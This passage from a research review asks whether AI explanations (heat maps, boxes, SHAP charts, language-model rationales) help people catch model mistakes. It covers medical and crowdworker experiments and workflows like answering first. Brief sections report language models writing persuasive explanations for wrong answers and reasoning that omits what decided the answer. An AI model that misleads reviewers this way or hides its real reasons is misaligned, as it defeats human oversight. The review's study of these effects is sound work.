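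According to the fitted model, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.9 times as high without highlights as with them at a difficulty of 0.2. The difference disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, and on the hardest biographies people accepted slightly more wrong predictions with highlights.

The evidence for this pattern isn't strong. The change with difficulty was only just significant (*p* = 0.039), and the matching result for accuracy wasn't significant. Even on easy biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with the AI's wrong predictions more often than people without any AI did.

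The two experiments disagree less than it seems, because their tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to search, but anyone who keeps going will find the one right exit. An explanation is more valuable in a larger maze because working without it takes more effort. A biography is hard because two answers are plausible, and rereading it won't settle which is right. The more ambiguous the biography, the less likely a check is to expose the machine's mistake, because the reader has no firm answer to compare with the machine's.

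Zhang and colleagues point out that medical images are usually hard because the diagnosis is doubtful, not because the image is larger. They suggest that highlights could be more useful to people who supervise the automatic removal of online posts, where most mistakes are obvious to anyone who looks.

### Heat maps and brain tumours

Experts reading images provide a harder test because the explanations come from real models. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees to judge from scans whether each of 25 patients had glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of brain tumour, or a lower-grade tumour. They answered first alone, then after seeing a model's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction. The researchers had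 compared 16 heat-map methods and picked the one that best reflected the model's computation.

The experts' average accuracy rose from 82.5% when they worked alone to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain could easily be due to chance. The model alone was right on 88% of the scans.

The paper's counts of individual decisions show what lies behind these averages:

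| Model's prediction | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct with prediction | Correct with heat map too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 670 | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Wrong | 89 | 50 | 42 | 43 |

(The totals give slightly lower accuracy than the averages, which give six people who dropped out early the same weight as those who finished.) The prediction corrected 36 wrong decisions and made eight correct ones wrong. The heat map produced a net gain of only one correct decision out of 89 in the bottom row, where the model was wrong and the heat map should have helped most.

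The map could probably have revealed the model's mistake only in rare cases, such as when the model relied on healthy tissue. If the model found the tumour but graded it wrongly, a map highlighting the tumour would look reassuring. The surgeons needed to know which features of the tumour suggested a high grade, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the maps did not provide this information.

The surgeons' ratings support this. They scored, from 0 to 10, how closely each map matched their clinical judgement. One map for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while one for a wrong prediction averaged 6.7. A surgeon who used a map's plausibility to decide whether to trust the prediction would have misjudged both.

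The surgeons were also more likely to want the explanation when they disagreed with the model. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it misses the 39 decisions in which surgeon and model had made the same mistake from the start. If surgeons take agreement to mean they don't need to check, they may not read even a perfect explanation in those cases.

### Models with a deliberate bias

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether heat maps expose a faulty model. In this randomised study, 457 American clinicians read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to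 diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The uncertainty runs from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but the maps are unlikely to have undone most of the loss.

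A heat map is a poor way to reveal this kind of bias because it can only mark areas of the X-ray, and the bias depends on whether the patient is over 80. A doctor might notice that the coloured area has nothing to do with pneumonia, but she would still have to work out that the model was responding to age. A one-sentence warning that the model diagnoses pneumonia too often in old people would be much easier to use.

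In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions, sometimes with a display supposedly showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups. Participants' decisions were less biased with the display than when they decided alone, but only marginally less biased than with the same kind of AI advice and no display. The displays came from a random number generator, so they gave no real information about which recommendations were wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a warning changes people's behaviour than that it helps them find mistakes.

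### Boxes and pointers

A box is more specific than a heat map. A radiologist may have to search a whole chest X-ray before rejecting a program's label of "abnormal", but if the program draws a box, she can check whether anything is inside it. The verification account therefore predicts that boxes help with false alarms. It gives no such reason to expect help with findings the program misses, because the program draws no box around them.

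The results in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) only partly fit this prediction. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions they saw results that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made these results wrong for 12 patients, with eight false alarms and four missed findings.

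On the four findings the AI missed, the radiologists failed to recommend a scan 2.7% of the time without AI and 33.0% of the time when the AI labelled the film normal. The failure rate was lower, at 20.7%, in the session where the AI also drew boxes on the films it labelled abnormal. On the false alarms, the radiologists recommended unnecessary scans 51.4% of the time without AI and 86.0% of the time with it. With boxes, the rate was still well above 51.4%.

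Radiologists caught more of the findings the program missed when they had boxes, which is odd because those films had no box to inspect. They may have learned from boxes on other films what the program tended to mark, or they may have treated a film without a box as one they had to search themselves. The improvement could also be chance, since it amounts to only about three of the 24 decisions per session (six people reading four films).

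*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers as they looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. They saw the heat map before the model's diagnosis, so it could show them where to look, but they couldn't yet use it to check the diagnosis. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

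| Model's diagnosis | Correct without AI | After the heat map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The map alone did not improve accuracy, even on examinations the model got right. Among those that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after participants saw the map and recovered only when they saw the diagnosis. Perhaps the map drew their attention to the wrong place or made them doubt something they had already found.

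The first column shows that the participants did better on the examinations the model got wrong than on those it got right. They could therefore have gained a lot from even this poor model if a good explanation had helped them see when to follow it. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, though, because some of the paper's counts disagree with each other. Many participants also looked at the X-rays on their phones, where a fine fracture is easy to miss.

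### Guessing a baby's age from a scan

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used an explanation that clinicians might find more natural. Their model estimated the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head by comparing parts of the image with parts of earlier images. The explanation showed the matching parts to indicate, for example, that this foetus looks like one known to be 30 weeks old.

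Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. The estimate clearly helped, but the further improvement with the explanation wasn't significant and might have come from practice, since the explanation always came last.

Individual participants differed widely from this average. With the explanation, one went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%, and their error fell by about seven days. This participant said that seeing the area the model used had made them trust it more. Another went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by more than four days. They said the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's opinion.

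A clinician can see when two images don't match, so the explanations could in principle expose a bad estimate. Several participants did notice poor matches, and one complained of boxes and heat maps that "often bore no relationship to the test image". But a poor match is weak evidence of a wrong estimate, since the model's average error was only 9.4 days, far lower than the clinicians'. Clinicians who rejected the model's estimate because the explanation looked wrong would often have rejected an estimate more accurate than their own.

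The main problem here was under-reliance. At the last stage, participants ignored the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than theirs about twice as often as they followed it when its estimate was further away. The task was partly responsible, because sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, and aren't trained to judge gestational age by eye. The model's explanation relied on comparing appearances, so they couldn't use their measuring skills.

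Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative closer to medical practice, in which a system for diagnosing heart conditions uses a diagram of the murmur to explain its diagnosis. A cardiologist can compare the diagram with what she hears through a stethoscope. She would then be checking the diagnosis against her own evidence about the patient, whereas a heat map mostly gives her information about the model.

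### The pooled evidence

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

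Given that finding, designers have little reason to expect much from adding an explanation of the usual kind. The finding is still consistent with the verification account, which also predicts an average near zero if most explanations don't make checking easier. The pooled average combines very different explanations, such as a path drawn through a maze and a heat map over a tumour. It also combines right and wrong advice, on which the effects can cancel out. A proper test of the account would need to rate how well each explanation exposes errors, then compare the effects on wrong advice alone.

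For medical images, the evidence may be too weak to support such a comparison. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One is the tumour-grading study. Another randomly assigned 118 people to different kinds of explanation and found that altered images, which show what would have changed the model's answer, beat two kinds of heat map. But the participants weren't experts, and the study measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction, not the mistakes they caught.

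Some positive results don't show whether explanations help experts catch the machine's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. When all the advice is correct, people become more accurate by accepting more of it, so even an explanation that made them completely uncritical would have improved their accuracy.

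### Would professionals behave like crowdworkers?

Much of the evidence for the verification account comes from people recruited online, who may work quickly because they earn little and lose nothing by being wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that this explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. They sorted studies by who took part and whether the task belonged to their job:

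| Participants and task | Evidence of automation bias |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake | Five studies found it |
| Experts on tasks unlike their own work | Two studies found it |
| Experts on their own kind of task | Three studies found much weaker evidence, and four found none |

This pattern comes from counting studies, which doesn't measure how strong the bias is, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. (The survey reports that nine studies found automation bias, although its groups add up to ten.) Most of the studies that found the bias also asked people to predict the future, such as whether an offender would be rearrested, which is harder than judging a present condition. The kind of task might therefore explain some of the apparent difference between people.

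Wrong suggestions can mislead professionals too, even in their own kind of work. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment described earlier were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Expertise may give some protection, but experts still need a good check.

In the fourth maze experiment, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents made people accept fewer wrong answers, so a doctor who cares about her patient may check more often than someone earning $4 for a session. But a doctor's time is also more valuable, and she may have 40 patients waiting. We can't tell from the maze results which matters more in a hospital, the greater benefit of catching an error or the greater burden of checking for one.

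Expertise can also affect whether an explanation helps. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature contributions helped people rely on a model more appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about. A fraud analyst who knows that a certain delivery company reuses addresses could spot a bad reason for a flag that a crowdworker would miss. But Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped non-experts read X-rays, while experts didn't improve significantly, perhaps because they already knew where to look.

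The verification account can fit either result after the fact, since knowledge can make an explanation easier to check but also less necessary. This flexibility is a weakness. Researchers could make the account more precise by measuring beforehand how long experts need to check each explanation and how many planted errors they find with it. Few studies could do this, since only 12 of the 41 papers in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey tested the experts the system was intended for.

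## Explanations written by language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might explain the flag on the camera order like this: "This looks like a stolen card. Thieves often send valuable goods to a new address, and they order at night while the cardholder is asleep." The analyst can read this explanation in a few seconds, but it gives her nothing to check that she couldn't already see in the order. According to the verification account, then, it shouldn't help her much.

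### An argument for the flag

A SHAP chart only divides the score among the inputs, but a written rationale gives reasons to believe that the payment is fraudulent. A language model could write an equally fluent rationale for the payment being legitimate, such as that the customer is on holiday and sending a present to a relative.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked language models to explain wrong answers. The models often made those answers look right to people and to other language models acting as judges. For instance, they reframed the question or mentioned only the details that supported the wrong answer. The human raters agreed poorly with each other, so the experiment is better evidence that language models can write such explanations than of how many people would believe them.

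The experiment also shows that a language model can write a rationale for an answer it was given, so a rationale need not describe how anyone reached the answer. A similar problem can arise when a shop uses a random forest to score a payment and a language model to write the reasons. Even if the language model receives the SHAP values, it can still add a motive or a story that played no part in the score.

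*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that a language model can generate an explanation along with its prediction, so nobody has to analyse the model afterwards. Explaining its own answer might also make the model seem more trustworthy. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what actually decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, its written reasoning often didn't mention the hint.

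Written reasoning could hide the fact that a flag depends on the customer's nationality, as a misleading SHAP chart can. But Shapley values are at least calculated from the model's own scores, and someone else can repeat the calculation.

### Medical students and 15 prescriptions

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of written explanations separately for right and wrong advice. The 257 participants were fourth- to sixth-year medical students in China, although the paper calls them physicians. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each question, the student divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, predicted how much more certain the advice would make them, then saw the advice and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded students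 for reporting their probabilities honestly.

The advice came from the language model GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank. The students had averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. Two groups saw a single recommended drug, one with a written explanation and one without. The other two saw the model's top two drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%, again one with an explanation and one without. The table shows accuracy, which the paper defines as the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

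| Advice | Right, no explanation | Right, explained | Wrong, no explanation | Wrong, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| Both formats | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average effect depends on how often each happens:

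0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

So the explanations did more good than harm. If both effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average with any model that was right more than about 44% of the time. But the effects might change, since people may read a poor model's explanations more sceptically.

The effects were much larger where the advice could change the student's mind. Students whose first choice was right but who then got wrong advice gave the correct drug 35.7% of the time without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Students whose first choice was wrong but who then got right advice gave the correct drug 74.6% of the time without an explanation and 88.4% with one. Explanations moved students about 14 points toward the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The wrong recommendation itself probably did more damage than the explanation, since even without an explanation,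 students who had first chosen the correct drug gave it only 35.7% of the time.

Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations do more harm when the advice comes with probabilities, because a persuasive explanation removes the doubt that "70%" would otherwise create. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The harm was 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities and 3.1 points when it named a single drug, and the second figure wasn't statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 3.2 points for the 3.5-point gap, so the gap could easily be chance. When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities with an explanation still did about as well as those who saw a single drug without one.

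Students who knew more but were less sure of themselves lost the most, 12.4 points, from wrong advice that came with an explanation. Hospitals would have reason to worry if knowledgeable but unsure doctors reacted the same way. However, the researchers formed this group by splitting the sample twice at the median, and in their regression the effect of adding explanations to wrong advice didn't differ significantly between stronger and weaker students.

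### A model of persuasion

To explain these results, Khanna and colleagues extended Bayes' rule. Suppose a program is right with probability μ and its mistakes fall equally on the four wrong drugs. A perfect reasoner who relied on this accuracy would multiply her odds on the recommended drug by 4μ ÷ (1 − μ), which is about 10.8 when μ is 0.73. The researchers add a factor for the explanation:

odds after = odds before × [4μ ÷ (1 − μ)] × exp(λ*q*)

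Here *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly this sways the reader. A language model writes the explanation without information about whether its answer is right, so Khanna and colleagues assume that *q* is the same on average for right and wrong answers. In that case, the reader learns nothing from *q* about whether the answer is right, but changes her mind as if she had.

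Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that the recommended drug is correct before she sees the advice, and the explanation doubles the odds she gives it. In the second row of this table, the recommendation is wrong, and she had given the correct drug an 80% chance of being right.

| Recommendation | Probability on the correct drug, no explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 71% |
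| Wrong | 40% | 26% |

The same explanation factor helps by 16 points in one case and harms by 14 in the other. It has the same effect as believing the program is right 84% of the time instead of 73%.

In conversation, people often give better clues about how sure they are than language models do. An unsure colleague may hesitate or hedge, and Khanna and colleagues cite research by Graeber and others which found that listeners can use such signs. A language model can sound equally sure whether it diagnoses a heart attack or an inflammation that resembles one.

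The assumption about *q* may be too strong. An explanation that defends the wrong drug may have to leave out something in the patient's history, and a doctor who knows the subject could notice. In their main tests, Khanna and colleagues measured how beliefs changed and inferred from this that the explanations were equally persuasive.

The researchers worked backwards from each student's change in probabilities to the program accuracy that would have justified it. For right advice, this implied accuracy was 83.9% without explanations and 88.2% with them. For wrong advice, it was 75.8% and 79.2%. The paper emphasises that students treated explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, but they also treated unexplained advice as 10.9 points more accurate than it was, so explanations account for only about 4 of the 15 points. When the advice was a single wrong drug, implied accuracy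 was slightly lower with an explanation (78.6%) than without one (80.0%), which doesn't fit the idea that explanations strengthen all advice equally.

The paper's dollar estimates deserve little weight. It values giving everyone explanations at $1.82 billion a year, by multiplying the 3.3-percentage-point gain by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses and $11,000 per error. But that product is $181.5 billion, about a hundred times the published figure. The calculation also treats a higher probability on an exam answer as a medical error avoided.

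The paper argues for withholding some explanations, and puts the value of explaining advice only to less competent doctors at $2.59 billion. That figure appears to apply their average gain of 4.7 points to everyone, although they were half the sample. Averaged over all the students, the gain would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining the advice to everyone.

### Skin images shown to doctors and the public

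Qualified doctors might resist a persuasive explanation better than students did. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people with images of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

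HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous and doctors listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. The researchers compared predictions shown only with their confidence to predictions that also came with similar images, a heat map or an explanation by a language model.

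DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone or similar images did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. Explanations often made lay people more confident, whether or not the AI was right. HospiMedica adds that people often found vague or generic explanations more convincing, which supports Khanna and colleagues' idea that a reader's sense of quality is a poor guide to accuracy.

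The doctors were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the prediction and a written explanation. DHInsights notes that this difference wasn't statistically significant, though HospiMedica reports that doctors did best without an explanation. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that adding a written explanation made the doctors' diagnoses better or worse.

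The explanations did improve the match between the doctors' confidence and their accuracy. This could be useful because a doctor who is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. The finding also somewhat supports a remark by Orson Xu, the lead author, in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner."

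Medical training could explain the difference between the groups, but so could their different tasks. When the AI disagreed with a lay person's answer to a yes-or-no question, she could only keep her answer or switch to the AI's, whereas a doctor making a list could add the AI's suggestion and keep her own. To separate the effects of training and task, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question about the same images.

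### Screening proposals for a competition

Experience in a field doesn't seem to be enough protection when there is no clear right answer. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition at MIT. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers, from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, treated the judgement of four experts as the correct answer. (This appears to be the study that Lane and colleagues described in a 2024 working paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.)

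The language model's recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions when given without a rationale. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, adding a rationale made the evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions further. They were also less likely to challenge the model when it was wrong.

As with the SHAP charts, following more wrong recommendations can cancel out the benefit of following more right ones.

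In this experiment, though, "wrong" meant only that the four experts disagreed. An entry they disliked might have succeeded, so an evaluator who went against both them and the language model may have had better judgement than her score suggested. By contrast, a payment either was or wasn't fraudulent, even if the shop never finds out.

### Knowledge that only the reviewer has

A rationale could be especially harmful if it led the reviewer to neglect information the machine lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 people recruited online who played hiring managers. The participants saw ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's recommendation.

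For the first 20 candidates, participants and the language model both had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the model didn't have this rating. One group saw only the model's recommendations. The second also saw a brief passage of reasoning, and the third saw a longer one with three lines of argument for the same recommendation.

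| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Everyone relied less on the AI when they had information it lacked, as they should have. But people who saw the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance less and gained less from the extra rating. Longer arguments made no clear difference to how often they agreed with the AI.

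In the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people used an algorithm better when they knew which inputs it used. Here everyone knew which input was missing, and showing the reasoning still made them agree with the AI more. The camera-shop analyst could react the same way. She may know from a phone call that the order is a present, and that the fraud model has no record of the call, yet still give too much weight to a fluent three-sentence explanation about thieves.

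"Crowds out" is a strong phrase, because people who saw the reasoning still kept more than four fifths of the benefit. The comparison may also overstate the loss. Chen, Gao and Liang say the reasoning slightly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, and a group that starts out more accurate can gain less from the extra rating even if it finishes just as accurate.

The participants weren't experts, and they had little reason to care about imaginary candidates beyond the 7.5 cents they earned for each correct decision. The researchers think that professionals might be more confident in their own knowledge, or more impressed by reasoning in the jargon of their field. Participants also saw an edited version of the language model's reasoning, as users of many chatbots do. The experiment therefore tested how readers respond to plausible reasoning, whether or not it was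 faithful.

### When a written explanation helps, and a result that changed

Written explanations can also help people catch mistakes, at least on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on visual puzzles, in which a person picks the shape that completes a pattern, and on logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose problems so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Each group had 20 people.

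| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, probabilities for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic, nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic, explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic, explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic, probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

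The first version of the paper, from April 2026, described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more willing to follow the AI without making them more accurate. The puzzle results seem to illustrate this well, since people who read an explanation corrected less than half as many mistakes as people who saw probabilities. That version reported a significant difference in correction rates between the groups, but it gave the same test result for overall accuracy.

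In the revised version of August 2026, the paradox is gone and the difference in correction rates on the puzzles is no longer significant (*p* = 0.055). The percentages represent 13 and 30 corrected answers out of 80 in each group. The gap is large, but each group's 80 answers came from only 20 people, so a few unusually trusting or sceptical participants could have produced much of it. A *p*-value just above the usual limit of 0.05 leaves open whether the explanations did harm, and a larger experiment could answer that question.

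Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups received answers from different programs. The explanation group's answers came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probability group's came from a neural network trained on such puzzles. One program's mistakes may have been easier to notice than the other's.

The best evidence for the paradox comes from a smaller experiment, in which 27 people solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a heat map or a written explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. This increase is small and may have occurred partly because participants were asked a third time.

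On the logic questions, people who read the language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because the reader can follow its steps in words, like the question. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the sentences back into shapes. This fits the verification account, since a reader can check each step of an argument about a short passage against the passage itself, which a fraud analyst cannot do because she has no passage that contains the answer.

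In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations had no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence on the same kind of question. Cohen and colleagues used a much newer language model, ChatGPT-5, whose explanations may have been easier to check. But their result comes from ten questions, and even the people who read these explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

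The revised paper may also still contain a version of the original error. For the logic questions, it gives the same test result for the correction of mistakes as for overall accuracy (*H* = 22.30, effect size 0.254). Two different measures would rarely give the same result, so the test behind the claim that the groups differed significantly in correcting mistakes needs recalculating. Cohen and colleagues have published each participant's answers, so other researchers can do this.

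## Workflows meant to keep the reviewer's judgement independent

When a flag comes with an explanation, the analyst usually still sees the flag before deciding. An organization can also delay the flag, hide the recommendation, or test its analysts while they work. These measures block only some of the ways a flag influences a decision, and several also lead people to reject good advice.

### Answering before the flag appears

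The simplest measure is to hide the score until the analyst has given her own answer. She opens the camera order, reads the file and records "approve". She then sees the 0.80 and decides whether to change her answer. During that first reading, the score can't anchor her estimate, direct her attention or lead her to close the file early. Once she sees it, she may still count the new address twice, or fear getting into trouble for overruling the model.

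Even if the score is hidden, a reviewer who receives only flagged payments knows that the model flagged each one as suspicious. To hide the flag, the shop would have to mix in unflagged payments and pay her to read them too.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this measure as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for steps that interrupt quick judgements to make people think. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

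| Help from the AI | Right on all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

With a forcing step, people caught more than three times as many of the AI's mistakes, but people with no AI did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have caught more mistakes partly because they rejected more of the AI's advice overall, including advice that was right.

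The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly from each other. Participants found them more complex than an immediate suggestion, and people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its workflow based on staff preference could easily choose the wrong one.

The effect was smaller among experts. *Who Goes First?* (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. A program gave each finding a probability and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output immediately and reported 71% of the flagged findings. The other eight, who had to give provisional answers before seeing it, reported 65%.

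Comparing findings just above and just below the threshold gives a better idea of the flag's own effect, because a 61% probability is hardly stronger evidence than 59%, but only the first gets a flag.

| Radiologists | Reported when just below the threshold | Reported when just above it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the flags at once | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
| Answered first | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

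The radiologists who answered before seeing the flags changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterwards, so most of their 15-point gap probably comes from the findings themselves. The extra 13 points in the group that saw the flags first are a more reasonable estimate of what an early flag adds.

It is less clear whether those 13 points did harm. The program was more accurate (94%) than either group of radiologists (91% and 90%), so those who answered first and then changed almost nothing were ignoring mostly good advice. On the findings experts are most likely to agree about, radiologists who saw the flags from the start were right more often than those who answered first when the program was right (96% against 94%), and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

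Radiologists who had to answer first didn't take measurably longer than the other group, averaging 191 seconds per image against 189. They still rated the program much lower for speed, and found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group.

The machine's judgement can also lose its independence. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen gave clinicians a customised version of the language model GPT-4. The model made its own diagnosis either before or after the clinician's, then wrote a comparison of the two. In this trial of 70 clinicians, participants scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with traditional resources.

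When the AI went second, however, it often repeated what the clinician had said, despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a check of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. A clinician could easily take such a match as confirmation, but an AI that copies her answer will also copy her mistakes. The obvious remedy is to withhold her answer from the AI until it has recorded its own.

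### Where to put the extra step

It matters which choice a forcing step makes more laborious. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated workspace for psychologists, lets the user confirm the AI's recommendation with one click but asks for a short statement to override it. This may prevent careless overrides, but the extra work could also discourage people from correcting wrong suggestions, as it did in the experiment with 2,784 participants mentioned earlier. A team worried about over-reliance should put the extra step on accepting the flag, or on both choices.

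How much time a review takes also depends on the reviewer. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool with kidney specialists and obstetricians. Junior clinicians used the tool to organise and speed up their analysis, while senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticising the tool's output. Clinicians overall reported a lower mental workload with the tool, so a review can take longer without feeling harder.

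### Evidence without a recommendation

A more drastic option is never to show the recommendation. The analyst sees that the address is new and that the customer ordered from the same country last summer, but she sees no score or verdict, so she has to work out for herself what the evidence means. She can still count a fact twice, and whoever selects the evidence can still steer her.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. In separate experiments, participants saw a recommendation with an explanation, gave their own answer before seeing both, or saw only the explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. All three kinds of help improved their answers at the time.

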